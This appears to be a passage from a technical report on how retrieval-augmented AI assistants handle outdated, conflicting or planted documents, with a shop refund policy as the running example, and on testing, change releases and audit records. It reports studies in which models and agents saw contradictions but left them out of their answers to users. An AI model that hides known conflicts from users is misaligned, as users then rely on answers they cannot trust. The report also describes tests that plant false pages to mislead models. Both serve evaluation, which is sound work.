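The two documents in these tests also differed in content, so it is hard to tell how much the models' answers depended on time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document, question, answer options and instructions twice, changing only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. One date was before the recommendation changed and the other was after. A model that handles time correctly gives the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

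One version of the prompt gave only the dates, one added a sentence on when the old recommendation stopped applying, and one put that information in a small table. The scores below are the share of old answers while the document was valid minus the share after it had expired, in percentage points. A score of 100 means that the model always gave the old answer before the document expired and never afterwards, and 0 means that the date made no difference.

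| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The first column makes the models look worse than they are. A model can't infer from a 2015 document and a 2024 question that the rule ended in between, because many rules from 2015 still apply. It would have to know about the change already.

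This probably explains why printing the year beside each statement worked so well in Murshed's tests. Those prompts contained both the old and current values, so the models could compare the years. A date helps a model choose between two versions in its prompt, but the model can't learn from it that a newer version exists elsewhere.

A further experiment tested whether the large models used the current date. For each model, the researchers took 20 questions on which its preference switched correctly and copied the internal numbers at the position of the current date from the "still valid" prompt into the "expired" one. This moved the preference for the old answer by about as much as changing the date itself did. Copying the numbers at the position of the document's own date had almost no effect.

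For the shop, the lesson is to state the period in which each rule applies, and not just when someone last edited the page. Suppose the change took effect on 1 June 2026. The retrieved part of the prompt could then read:

> Today's date is 20 June 2026.
>
> Customers may return any item ordered before 1 June 2026 for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
>
> Customers may return any item ordered on or after 1 June 2026 for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.

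With this wording, the old rule is safe even if it is retrieved without the new one, because a capable model can infer that it doesn't cover a jacket ordered last week. However, whoever writes the old page won't know the end date yet, so someone has to add it when the rule changes. The dates also have to be in the same chunk as the rule, or the prompt may include the rule without them. The start and end dates that Yadav's and Xu's systems store in the index would also work if the software included them in the prompt. A small model may still ignore the dates, so for small models it is safer to have a program compare them and leave out the rule that doesn't apply.

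Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the prompt, with a re-ranker that scores each of the four most similar documents d as

score = 0.5 · cos(q, d) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · s(d)

Here r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and s is 1 if the document explicitly says it replaces an earlier one. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, which still left it between 53 and 61 per cent. Without dates, the rate fell by at most 4 points and in one case rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document. It would also do little for a shop that changes its rules twice a year, because r uses only the year and gives pages from January and June the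 same value.

### When the prompt contains both versions

The first large test of how models handle outdated text was HoH, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation". Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and turning the factual changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The prompt included each passage's last-modified date and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

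Given the right passage and a similar but unhelpful one, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and 4 per cent wrongly, and said it didn't know the rest. Adding one outdated passage reduced correct answers to 81 per cent and raised wrong ones to 14 per cent. By contrast, increasing the number of unhelpful passages from one to six reduced correct answers by less than a percentage point. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 80 to 54 per cent when the outdated passage was added.

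The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order depended on the model, so a developer couldn't rely on either one. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88 per cent with the newest passage first and 74 per cent with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent with the newest first and 64 per cent with the oldest first.

Favouring recent pages in the search cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88 to 50 per cent, but it also cut the share with a relevant document there from 87 to 70 per cent.

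These models are old now, and the test has a design weakness. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all the test's misleading passages are older than the right one, so a program that always picked the newest document would do very well without understanding anything. Their own test suite, TREK, is meant to prevent this shortcut.

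### Missing evidence or misleading evidence

The first part of TREK consists of 144 questions about fast-changing facts, which models answer with live web search. The questions come from three existing collections, and many require several steps. These are the shares of correct answers for five of the models, all set to reason at length:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
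| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because Hu and colleagues scored responses against the original reference answers, some of which were out of date.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a web-searching assistant wrongly tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days. The assistant may have searched for the wrong shop, the search engine may have missed the current page, or the search may have returned that page and the assistant still got the answer wrong. TREK distinguishes these cases by checking the search results and then running the model again.

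The check looks for the "gold" evidence (the pages known to contain the answer) or other pages with the same facts. If the evidence is missing, a language model judges the search queries. Poor queries count as a query failure and adequate ones as a retrieval failure. Next, the model under test answers the question again from the gold evidence alone. If it is still wrong, it has misread or misinterpreted the evidence. If it is right, it answers once more with the gold evidence mixed into everything the search returned. If it is now wrong, the other pages distracted it. The reruns happen even when the search failed, so one wrong answer can have two causes.

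Of the failures examined, 89 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 100 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a fault after retrieval, while 28 and 23 per cent respectively involved a fault in the queries or the search. Most of the faults after retrieval were distraction by conflicting pages. Two human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic labels. The results rest on only a few dozen hard questions, because the percentages and published significance tests are consistent only with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

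It also contradicts an earlier paper, *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which identified retrieval as the main bottleneck, according to Hu and colleagues. *Doctor-RAG* records only the earliest fault, so a wrong answer caused by both retrieval and a later step counts as a retrieval failure. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because 13 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures would still fall after retrieval under this rule. The quality of the search tool probably matters more. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 per cent with OpenAI's own search, 41.0 per cent with the search service Tavily and 36.1 per cent with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are lower than its score without search. A study that used one of these weaker tools could easily conclude that retrieval was the problem.

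The difference between "not retrieved" and "not used" is also unclear. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. TREK's check would count the right page as retrieved if its address appeared anywhere in the search results, even if the model never opened it.

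Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and six set-ups of open models on 223 facts that had changed after the models' training. When the models saw only short extracts from search results, 6.4 per cent of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3 per cent when they opened a page and cited it. On 50 claims about sport, putting the page directly into the prompt helped further. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when given the page. For gpt-oss-20b the number fell from 11 to 1, but the much smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49.

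Overall accuracy on direct questions in this study was 86 to 95 per cent, far above TREK's figures, but the questions were simpler. Most asked for one fact that a single page could settle. So current models handle an ordinary changed fact quite well if they read the right page, and TREK's result seems to apply mainly to harder questions with many conflicting sources. The refund question is a simple one, and the shop's private index pastes whole chunks into the prompt, so the model doesn't need to open any pages.

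### Why the newest page can be wrong

TREK's second part drops live search and uses fixed sets of documents, which makes it possible to vary the kind of misleading page. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, the wrong pages can be of four types:

- an outdated page, from before the latest award
- a recent page about a slightly different question, such as which performing artist has won most often
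- an outdated page republished under a new date
- a page with a deliberately false name inserted

All of these except the first type can be as new as the correct page or newer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as Hu and colleagues made the mixture harder, while the total number of misleading pages stayed roughly the same.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
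|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated pages and similar questions | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| With all four types, web addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| With all four types, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only 6 to 7 points, which supports the criticism of HoH. Most of the drop came from the republished and false pages, and for Qwen3.8-27B the pages on similar questions lowered the score by just 2 more points. The prompt also instructed the models to sort conflicting values by date and choose the latest one that still applied. Part of the drop therefore comes from models following this instruction and choosing old claims with new dates.

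The models relied heavily on labels. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct pages with those of republished and false ones lowered it by 23.6 points. The false pages had obvious addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", and those of real false pages would be harder to spot.

All of this can happen in a shop without an attacker. If the shop moves to new publishing software, the import may stamp every old page with today's date, which could make last year's blog post about 30-day refunds the newest page on the subject. Or someone may write a new page that gives 14 days for sale items, and a rule that always takes the newest page would then give the wrong refund period for an ordinary jacket. The stated periods in the example prompt avoid the first mistake because they are part of the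 text, which the import doesn't change. To avoid the second, the new page has to say clearly that it covers only sale items.

Having the model select the trustworthy pages and then answer in a second step helped in the hardest cases. With all four types and visible addresses, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent. With only outdated pages and similar questions, it lowered the score slightly, from 55.6 to 52.8 per cent. It requires a second call to the model for every question.

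### Whether the user hears about the conflict

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro give such warnings. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. For each question, another model then wrote a credible document supporting a wrong answer.

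In multiple-choice tests with these documents, the models adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so least often. Across this and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document contradicted the model's own knowledge. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, the conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning than in the explanation to the user.

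When Luo and colleagues gave models realistic writing tasks, the models mostly warned about conflicts that a user might have spotted anyway. Nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only about a quarter did when they were most plausible. The study used invented documents rather than outdated ones, but a policy page that was correct last year is about as plausible as a document can be, so warnings about it are probably rare too. The tests used no standing instructions, and a developer who asks for warnings might get more.

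Asking for warnings can make answers less accurate, though. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that agents were far less accurate when they received two passages with contradictory answers than when the two passages agreed. Accuracy fell from 58 to 3 per cent for an agent running on GPT-5 and from 60 to 6.5 per cent for one running on Qwen3.5-27B. These drops may partly reflect the scoring, which matched the text of each answer against a reference. The agents often noticed a conflict early in the run but didn't follow it up or mention it at the end. Adding a standing instruction often made them admit uncertainty more, but it also lowered their accuracy.

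Instead of asking for general caution, the shop can write a template for specific cases. If the prompt contains two refund periods but doesn't specify which orders each covers, the assistant should quote both and refer the customer to staff. If the prompt does specify this, the assistant only needs to ask when the customer ordered the jacket.

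## How can a system be tested when its prompt changes with its documents?

A developer who has written a template like that will want to test it, perhaps by asking the assistant 200 typical questions and checking the answers. If the prompt is fixed, the result holds until someone changes the prompt or the model. An assembled prompt also changes with its documents, so the same result covers much less.

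### Why a pass covers less

Suppose the index holds 10,000 chunks and five go into each prompt. The order of the passages can change the answer, as Ouyang and colleagues found, so each ordering counts as a separate context:

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996 ≈ 10²⁰

Two hundred questions test at most 200 of these contexts. As with the smaller help centre counted earlier, hardly any of the possible contexts would ever come up, and two customers who ask about returning a jacket will probably get the same five chunks. Kim and colleagues proposed a more practical measure called chunk coverage, which is the share of chunks that a set of tests retrieves at least once. Covering all 10,000 chunks takes at least 2,000 questions, since each retrieves five. Covering every pair of chunks would take at least five million questions, because there are about 50 million pairs and each prompt contains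 ten of them. A tester can therefore check most chunks individually, but not how they read together.

A pass also applies to only one snapshot of the corpus and index. If the shop changes its refund period the day after the test, the system will answer refund questions from prompts that were not tested. The expected answers go out of date too. Hu and colleagues traced 86 per cent of the annotation errors they found to facts or pages that had changed.

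Many questions also have no single right answer. "How do I return a jacket?" has dozens of good answers, and a model may answer differently each time it gets the same prompt. A tester who compares answers before and after an update will therefore see many differences that the update didn't cause.

### Measuring answer churn

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, developed a way to separate differences caused by a change in documents from those that appear when the same system answers a question twice. Their main experiment used 400 real Google queries from the Natural Questions collection. The system searched different snapshots of the web, each consisting of either one of seven parts of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, or all seven together. The model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), the prompt, the retriever and the number of documents per question (eight) stayed the same.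 The system answered each question twice with each snapshot, and a model judged whether any two answers meant the same. The judge was not shown which snapshot they came from.

Answer churn is the disagreement between snapshots minus the disagreement within a snapshot. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two answers from the old snapshot and b₁ and b₂ the two from the new one, and let d be 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. The churn for one question is then

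D = ¼ [d(a₁,b₁) + d(a₁,b₂) + d(a₂,b₁) + d(a₂,b₂)] − ½ [d(a₁,a₂) + d(b₁,b₂)]

The shop's refund question could produce these results, among others:

| Answers from old snapshot | Answers from new snapshot | Disagreement between | Disagreement within | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 30 days | 60 days, 60 days | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 days, 30 days | 30 days, 60 days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 days, 60 days | 30 days, 60 days | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

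With only two answers per snapshot, the score for a single question is very noisy and can even be negative. The average over many questions is more informative because positive and negative scores tend to cancel out if the update had no effect.

On Natural Questions, answers from different snapshots disagreed 21.125 per cent of the time, and answers from the same snapshot disagreed 10.875 per cent. The difference, 10.25 percentage points, is the churn. A tester who ran each question once per snapshot would have attributed all the disagreement to the update, although about half of it occurs when the snapshot stays the same.

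Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Ning and Li scored it by exact match, which requires the whole answer to equal a reference answer apart from formatting details. Of 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 went from a match to a non-match and 34 went the other way, so most of these changes cancelled out. Another 155 went from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer twice with the small corpus and a different answer twice with the large one. These stable flips account for nearly all of the churn. Some answers got worse. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system changed its answer from the *Devastator*, which matched the reference, to the *Executor*. Other answers improved. For example, the system named the actress who plays a television character after twice answering "UNKNOWN". Another question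 asked for the top three in the Grand National, a British horse race, without giving a year, and the answer changed from the 2013 race to the 2019 one.

In 35 of the 40 flips, none of the four answers matched the reference, partly because exact match is so strict that only about one answer in six passed. A more lenient scorer would probably have detected more of the changes, but gains and losses would still have cancelled out in the average.

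Ning and Li repeated the test with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 100 of the original questions.

| Test | Questions | Churn (points) | 95% interval | Change in accuracy (points) | Stable flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4 Flash | 400 | 10.25 | 7.2 to 13.4 | −1.5 | 40 |
| TriviaQA, V4 Flash | 200 | 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.5 | +1.25 | 5 |
| Natural Questions, V4 Pro | 100 | 8.75 | 4.0 to 14.3 | +3.0 | 6 |

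The effect on TriviaQA was much smaller, perhaps because the model needed retrieval less. Without it, the model matched the reference answer on 68 per cent of TriviaQA questions, compared with 18 per cent of those in Natural Questions.

An ordinary update shouldn't be expected to cause ten points of churn, because in this experiment the corpus grew several times over and, on average, only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same. It is reassuring that most answers survived such a large change. The numbers should carry over to other systems less well than the method, since the experiment added documents instead of replacing outdated ones, followed a single path of growth, and used models from one family. The system also searched only once before answering. In an agent that searches repeatedly, a changed result could make later searches worse, or a later search could correct it,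 and these results don't show which is more common.

### Drift in live search

With live web search, the retrieved pages change even if the developer does nothing. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ran the same web searches about three months apart for 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining facts. They compared the top three addresses by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of three that share two addresses score 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA when rank was ignored, and 0.30 and 0.24 when rank was taken into account.

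A model used the searches to judge whether another model's answers were right. It judged from memory if it was confident, searched the web if it wasn't, and abstained if it was still unsure. Badshah and colleagues set the confidence thresholds on questions with known answers, to keep the error rate (the share of the model's verdicts that were wrong) below a chosen target. They then applied the old thresholds to the new search results. With a target of 20 per cent, the error rate went from 16 to 15 per cent on TriviaQA and stayed at 18 per cent on HotpotQA. With a target of 10 per cent, it went from 8 to 9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 5 to 3 per cent on HotpotQA. The share of questions the model gave a verdict on also barely changed.

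Different pages can provide equally good evidence. But the mathematical guarantee behind the thresholds doesn't cover changed search results, so this is only an observation about two sets of questions. Most of those questions concern settled facts, on which new pages tend to agree with old ones. There is less reason to expect that agreement for facts that can change, such as a refund period or a price.

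In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) also found more stability than one might expect. They used 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, to search ten collections of code and documentation as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by 67 per cent between those dates. Yet for 202 of the 203 questions, the 2025 documents still supported every key fact in the original answer, because other projects' documentation now covered the same material.

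They also ranked 14 retrieval methods on both snapshots. For rankings based on the share of relevant documents in the top 50, the correlation between the snapshots was 0.978, with only one of the 91 pairs of methods changing places. For rankings based on how many of the key facts the top 20 documents cover, the correlation was 0.692, with 14 pairs changing places. A test from 2024 would therefore still have identified the better retrievers in 2025, though less reliably for answers that need several facts.

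These results depend on fresh labels. Kuissi and colleagues had a model judge which documents were relevant in each snapshot, so they tested whether old questions remain usable, but not whether old labels do. The key facts came from the original answers, so if the shop had run this test, its refund question would have counted as answerable as long as some page still gave 30 days. The researchers point out that the right answer may change in a corpus such as Wikipedia, and that the key facts may then need rewriting for each snapshot.

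### Testing retrieval and generation separately

Either the search or the model can cause a wrong answer, so testers usually measure the two separately. Retrieval tests need a list of the relevant chunks for each question. Suppose two chunks in the shop's index are relevant to the jacket question, and the top five results include only one of them, in second place. Recall, the share of relevant chunks found, is 1/2. Precision, the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, is 1/5. The reciprocal rank, one divided by the position of the first relevant chunk, is 1/2.

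These tests take little work, because nobody has to generate or judge an answer, and they quickly show when an update pushes the returns page out of the top five. They can't show whether the model reads the page correctly. They also depend on the labels. If nobody has relabelled the old returns page since the rule changed, the test still counts retrieving it as correct.

To test generation, the tester supplies the chunks directly and keeps them fixed. One test might contain the right chunk alone, another the right chunk among similar ones, and a third no relevant chunk, in which case the assistant should decline to answer. Even if retrieval and generation each pass their tests, the whole system can still fail, because the retriever may deliver combinations of chunks that the generation tests never included.

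### Faithfulness

Where no reference answer exists, a tester can check the answer against the retrieved text. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that this text supports. Suppose the prompt contains the chunks on the 60-day rule and on payment cards, and the assistant replies:

> You can return the jacket for a full refund within 60 days of delivery. The money goes back to the card you paid with, usually within five working days, and return postage is free.

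The answer contains four claims. The retrieved text supports the refund period, the payment card and the five working days but doesn't mention postage, so the faithfulness score is 0.75. The score gives every claim the same weight, so a made-up refund period would lower it by the same amount as made-up free postage.

The evaluation toolkit RAGAS combines a score for faithfulness with scores for whether the retrieved text and the answer are relevant to the question (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026, *RAG-TESTER*). Later tools give more detail. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim in an answer as supported, contradicted or without any basis in the retrieved text, and links it to the sentences that justify the label. A model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the retrieved text, so that the text can't influence their wording. RT4CHART then compares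 each claim with a few neighbouring sentences from the text at a time, and finally with the whole text.

In their example, an assistant describes the rules of a free trial in five claims. The text supports two of them, contradicts two and doesn't address the fifth, so the faithfulness is 0.4. One of the supported claims is that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. The evidence for it is spread across three sentences that are not all adjacent, so the sentence-by-sentence step misses the support and only the final step detects it.

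On 408 answers with carefully revised labels, the method found 72 per cent of the answers that contained an unsupported claim, and 85 per cent of its flags were correct. When Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers from a standard test, they found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported claims as the original labels had. Under the original labels, a detector that correctly flagged one of the missing cases would have been marked wrong.

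Faithfulness measures only whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text, so it can't detect outdated documents. If the prompt contains only the old returns page, the answer "30 days" scores 1 and the correct answer, "60 days", scores 0. An operator who watched only this score could see it rise while the assistant gave customers the wrong refund period.

### Model judges

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, because people can't read thousands of answers after every update. Maiztegui and colleagues checked how often their judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, was wrong when it failed an answer. They had four larger models reassess a sample of 382 answers it had marked as failures. By majority vote, the larger models found 74 of them (19.4 per cent) acceptable. The researchers reviewed by hand only the six cases without a clear verdict, so the true rate could be somewhat different. They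 didn't measure how many real failures the judge had passed, which would matter more to a shop about to release an update.

A judge that is allowed to abstain makes fewer errors but leaves more answers for people to judge. When Badshah and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on HotpotQA, it gave verdicts on 74 per cent of the answers at a target error rate of 20 per cent, on 4 per cent at a target of 10 per cent, and on none at 5 per cent. Larger current models would presumably do better, but lowering the target error rate would still mean more abstentions.

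Churn is easier to judge, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Ning and Li had a second judge from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, relabel the answer pairs for 50 questions, and the two judges agreed on 96 per cent of the pairs.

### Frozen corpora

If a system is tested on a frozen corpus, any change in the results must come from the model, the template, the retriever or chance. Murshed's dated facts and the second part of TREK, both described earlier, work this way. A developer comparing two embedding models should also freeze the corpus.

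Tests on a frozen corpus can't show what happens when the documents change. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) addresses the same problem for agents that operate websites. Tests on copies of websites are repeatable but static, while the live web changes in ways that experimenters don't control. Ishmam and Marino therefore made several frozen versions, rebuilding an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different eras of the web. They gave agents the same 231 tasks on each version. Text-based agents trained on only one version were brittle when the design changed.

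These versions differ in page design but not in facts, so they don't test whether an agent notices a new refund period. The shop could apply the same approach to documents by keeping snapshots from before and after each major policy change, running new models on all of them, and checking the answers against the policy in force on each date. An assistant that says "60 days" on every snapshot is probably not getting the answer from the prompt.

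### Generated tests

A model can do much of the work of writing test questions. RAG-TESTER, a tool built by Maiztegui and colleagues, reads a document, writes questions with expected answers, runs them and has a judge mark the results. It favours passages that are hard to read and parts of the document that no question has covered yet. It also writes negative tests, which ask for information that the document doesn't contain. In one of these, the retrieved text was about flood protection, but the model being tested described the functions of the human respiratory system when it should have declined to answer.

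One testing tool generated 3,000 questions from 60 PDF documents and ran them on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model. A judge marked 21,633 of the 72,000 answers as failures, 6.6 per cent more than with a simpler question generator. The best combination failed 17 per cent of the time. The 30 documents from the internet produced 64 per cent more failures than the 30 model-written ones, so testing on model-written documents will probably make a system look better than it is.

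Some of the failures seem to be faults in the tests. In one test, the system had to give "a key recommendation" from a report. It gave one that is in the report, but the expected answer was a different recommendation from another passage. This happens because the generator writes each question from a single section and may not account for other sections that also answer it.

Each generated question ran against only the document it came from. The tests therefore didn't check whether the retriever would pick a new returns page over an old one, which is where trouble is most likely after an update. Generated tests also can't reveal errors in the documents, because the expected answers come from those documents. If someone types "600 days" on the returns page, "600 days" becomes the expected answer. Generated tests can show whether the system can use a new page, but a person has to confirm that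 the page is right.

### Finding the faulty stage

A correct answer can hide a retrieval fault. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's assistant what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the relevant section, but the model knows the answer from training. The same fault will produce a wrong answer when the question is about the company's own procedures.

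Researchers put the same 300 questions to five open-source systems, for 1,500 runs. Two models labelled each stage of each run as faulty or not, and a third settled disagreements. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, but 202 of these still ended in a correct answer. The researchers also introduced faults on purpose. Cutting the search query in half or misspelling its main name produced a faulty query in all 150 attempts, but a wrong answer in only 19. When they removed the chunks containing the evidence, the labelling models confirmed a retrieval fault in 50 of 60 runs, and 49 of those ended in a wrong answer.

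RAGLog is a tool that looks for faulty stages in a running retrieval system by analysing its logs, without needing reference answers. It works out which stage made each call to an outside service, applies simple rules and similarity measures, and asks a small model questions such as whether any retrieved chunk contains the information needed. Programs trained on labelled examples then combine the results into a verdict for each stage. RAGLog found 78 per cent of the faulty stages, and 68 per cent of its flags were correct. Two general coding agents given the same logs, Claude Code and Codex, found fewer of the faulty stages (46 and 40 per cent), but more of their flags were correct (80 and 76 per cent). RAGLog's analysis takes about five seconds and costs half a US cent per question.

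The false alarms matter more in a system that usually works. RAGLog flagged 84 per cent of the runs with a fault and 13.6 per cent of those without one. More than a third of the runs in this test had a fault. If only 5 per cent of the shop's runs had one, RAGLog would flag about 420 runs with a fault and 1,290 without one among 10,000 questions, so three in four flags would be false alarms. An operator could still use the flags to spot a sudden increase after an update, but for individual answers they would only show which to check first.

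Like a faithfulness check, this method doesn't test whether the documents are correct. If the retriever returns the old refund rule and the model repeats it, every stage appears to have worked. To detect that error, a tester needs a dated expected answer that someone keeps current.

### Releasing a corpus update

In *RAGOps*, Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) argue that the documents need their own release process because they change far more often than the software. They recommend testing single steps such as embedding, then whole components such as retrieval, and finally the complete system. Ning and Li propose treating an index rebuild like a new version of the model. Neither team has tested a full procedure in practice, but their recommendations fit together well. The shop could release its change from 30 to 60 days as follows.

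1. Build the new index next to the old one, and give each snapshot an identifier that the system can store with every answer. Keep the old snapshot so that the operator can switch back.

2. Check the new documents for damaged text, missing dates, duplicates and contradictions. Xu and colleagues suggest using embedding similarity to detect contradictions, but Yadav's results suggest that this would flag repetitions just as often. For important rules, it is safer to search for every page that mentions refunds and have someone read them.

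3. Update the expected answers before running any tests, and mark which ones should change. Add questions about anything new, such as purchases made before the change.

4. Run only the retrieval step for all the test questions, on both snapshots. If a question gets the same chunks in the same order, its prompt is the same, and any difference in the answer would be chance. In Ning and Li's experiment no question kept all its documents, but an edit to one help page should leave most prompts unchanged.

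5. For the remaining questions, generate at least two answers from each snapshot, in mixed order in case the model provider changes something during the test. Have a judge compare them without knowing which snapshot they came from. Fixing the model's random seed makes runs easier to compare, as Xu and colleagues advise, but it also hides variation that customers will see.

6. Have people review the stable flips. Suppose the test set has 200 questions, 12 of them about the refund period, and that 14 answers flip, including 11 of the 12. The reviewers check those 11 against the new expected answers. They then look at the refund question that didn't flip, which may still be using an old page, and at the three other flips, which nobody intended.

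7. Run the security tests, then let the new snapshot answer real questions in the background while customers still get answers from the old one. If the results look right, switch over a small share of customers first.

The sixth step shows why a low churn figure shouldn't be the goal. An update that changes the refund period should change the answers about it, so zero churn would mean the update had failed. A limit on churn makes sense only for questions whose answers should stay the same. Even that limit is hard to check with a small test set, since Ning and Li's estimate from 100 questions could have been anywhere between 4 and 14 points. The shop would do better to read the individual changes.

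The test questions need updating after the release, because customers' questions change too. Xu and colleagues recommend measuring how similar real questions are to those in the test set, and adding new tests when too few of the real ones have a close match. Their example threshold is 85 per cent. A test question can match a real one in subject and still have an outdated expected answer.

Most of this procedure can't be used for an assistant that searches the live web, because its operator has no old index to compare with or return to and gets no notice before the pages change. The operator can still repeat the test at regular intervals and save the search results each time, so that the model can be rerun on the same text later. But the test will find a harmful change only after customers have been exposed to it.

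## What must be recorded to audit an answer afterwards?

Suppose a customer complains in August that a shop's AI assistant told her in June that she had 30 days to return a jacket. She kept it because she thought she was too late. The returns page now gives 60 days, and when staff ask the assistant, it also says 60 days. That answer doesn't show them what happened in June. The index may have held an old copy of the page, the retriever may have picked an archived page, or the software may have reused a saved answer. The model may have received the right rule and still given the wrong answer, or the customer may be misremembering.

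### The record

Staff can tell these cases apart only if the software saved a record when it answered. Here is an invented record for a question asked on 3 June 2026, two days after the new rule took effect.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Answer number and time | 20417, 3 June 2026, 09:14 |
| Question | How long do I have to send back a jacket? |
| Final prompt | Full text as sent, with its hash |
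| Index snapshot | 31 May 2026, 02:00 |
| First chunk | Returns page, chunk 2; hash 4be9…; last edited 12 January 2025; score 0.96; "Customers may return any item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery." |
| Second chunk | Payments page, chunk 1; hash a07d…; last edited 3 March 2025; score 0.64; "Refunds go to the original payment card, usually within five working days." |
| Retriever | Embedding model and version, cosine similarity, k = 2 |
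| Template | Version 14 |
| Model | Provider's exact version name |
| Settings | Temperature 0 (least randomness), at most 300 tokens |
| Output | You can return the jacket within 30 days of delivery. |
| Saved answer reused? | No |

The error came from the index, which used a snapshot taken the day before someone edited the page on 1 June. The model therefore received the old rule and repeated it. The ranking would have been at fault if the first chunk had come from the archived terms, and the model would have been at fault if the prompt had contained the 60-day rule.

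It helps to save the scores of the top 20 or so chunks, including those that didn't reach the prompt, because they show how close the right page came to being included. The saved prompt should be the exact text sent to the model, because a version rebuilt later from the template and chunks may differ, for example if the software shortened a long passage.

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for the programming language R that already logs much of this. Each entry contains the question, final prompt, answer, chunk identifiers and texts, model names and time, which is enough to see what the model received. The listed fields don't include hashes, scores or document dates, and without the dates an auditor couldn't tell how old the text was. The log is meant for evaluating systems, which requires less detail than settling a dispute.

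### Why an address is not enough

The chunk in the example came from the returns page, whose address hasn't changed. An auditor with only the address would find the 60-day rule there and might conclude that the model had misread it. A hash would show that the text has changed since June but couldn't restore the old version, so the shop has to keep the text itself. It can store each version of a chunk once and refer to it by its hash. This takes little space, since a help centre of 1,000 chunks contains about two megabytes of text.

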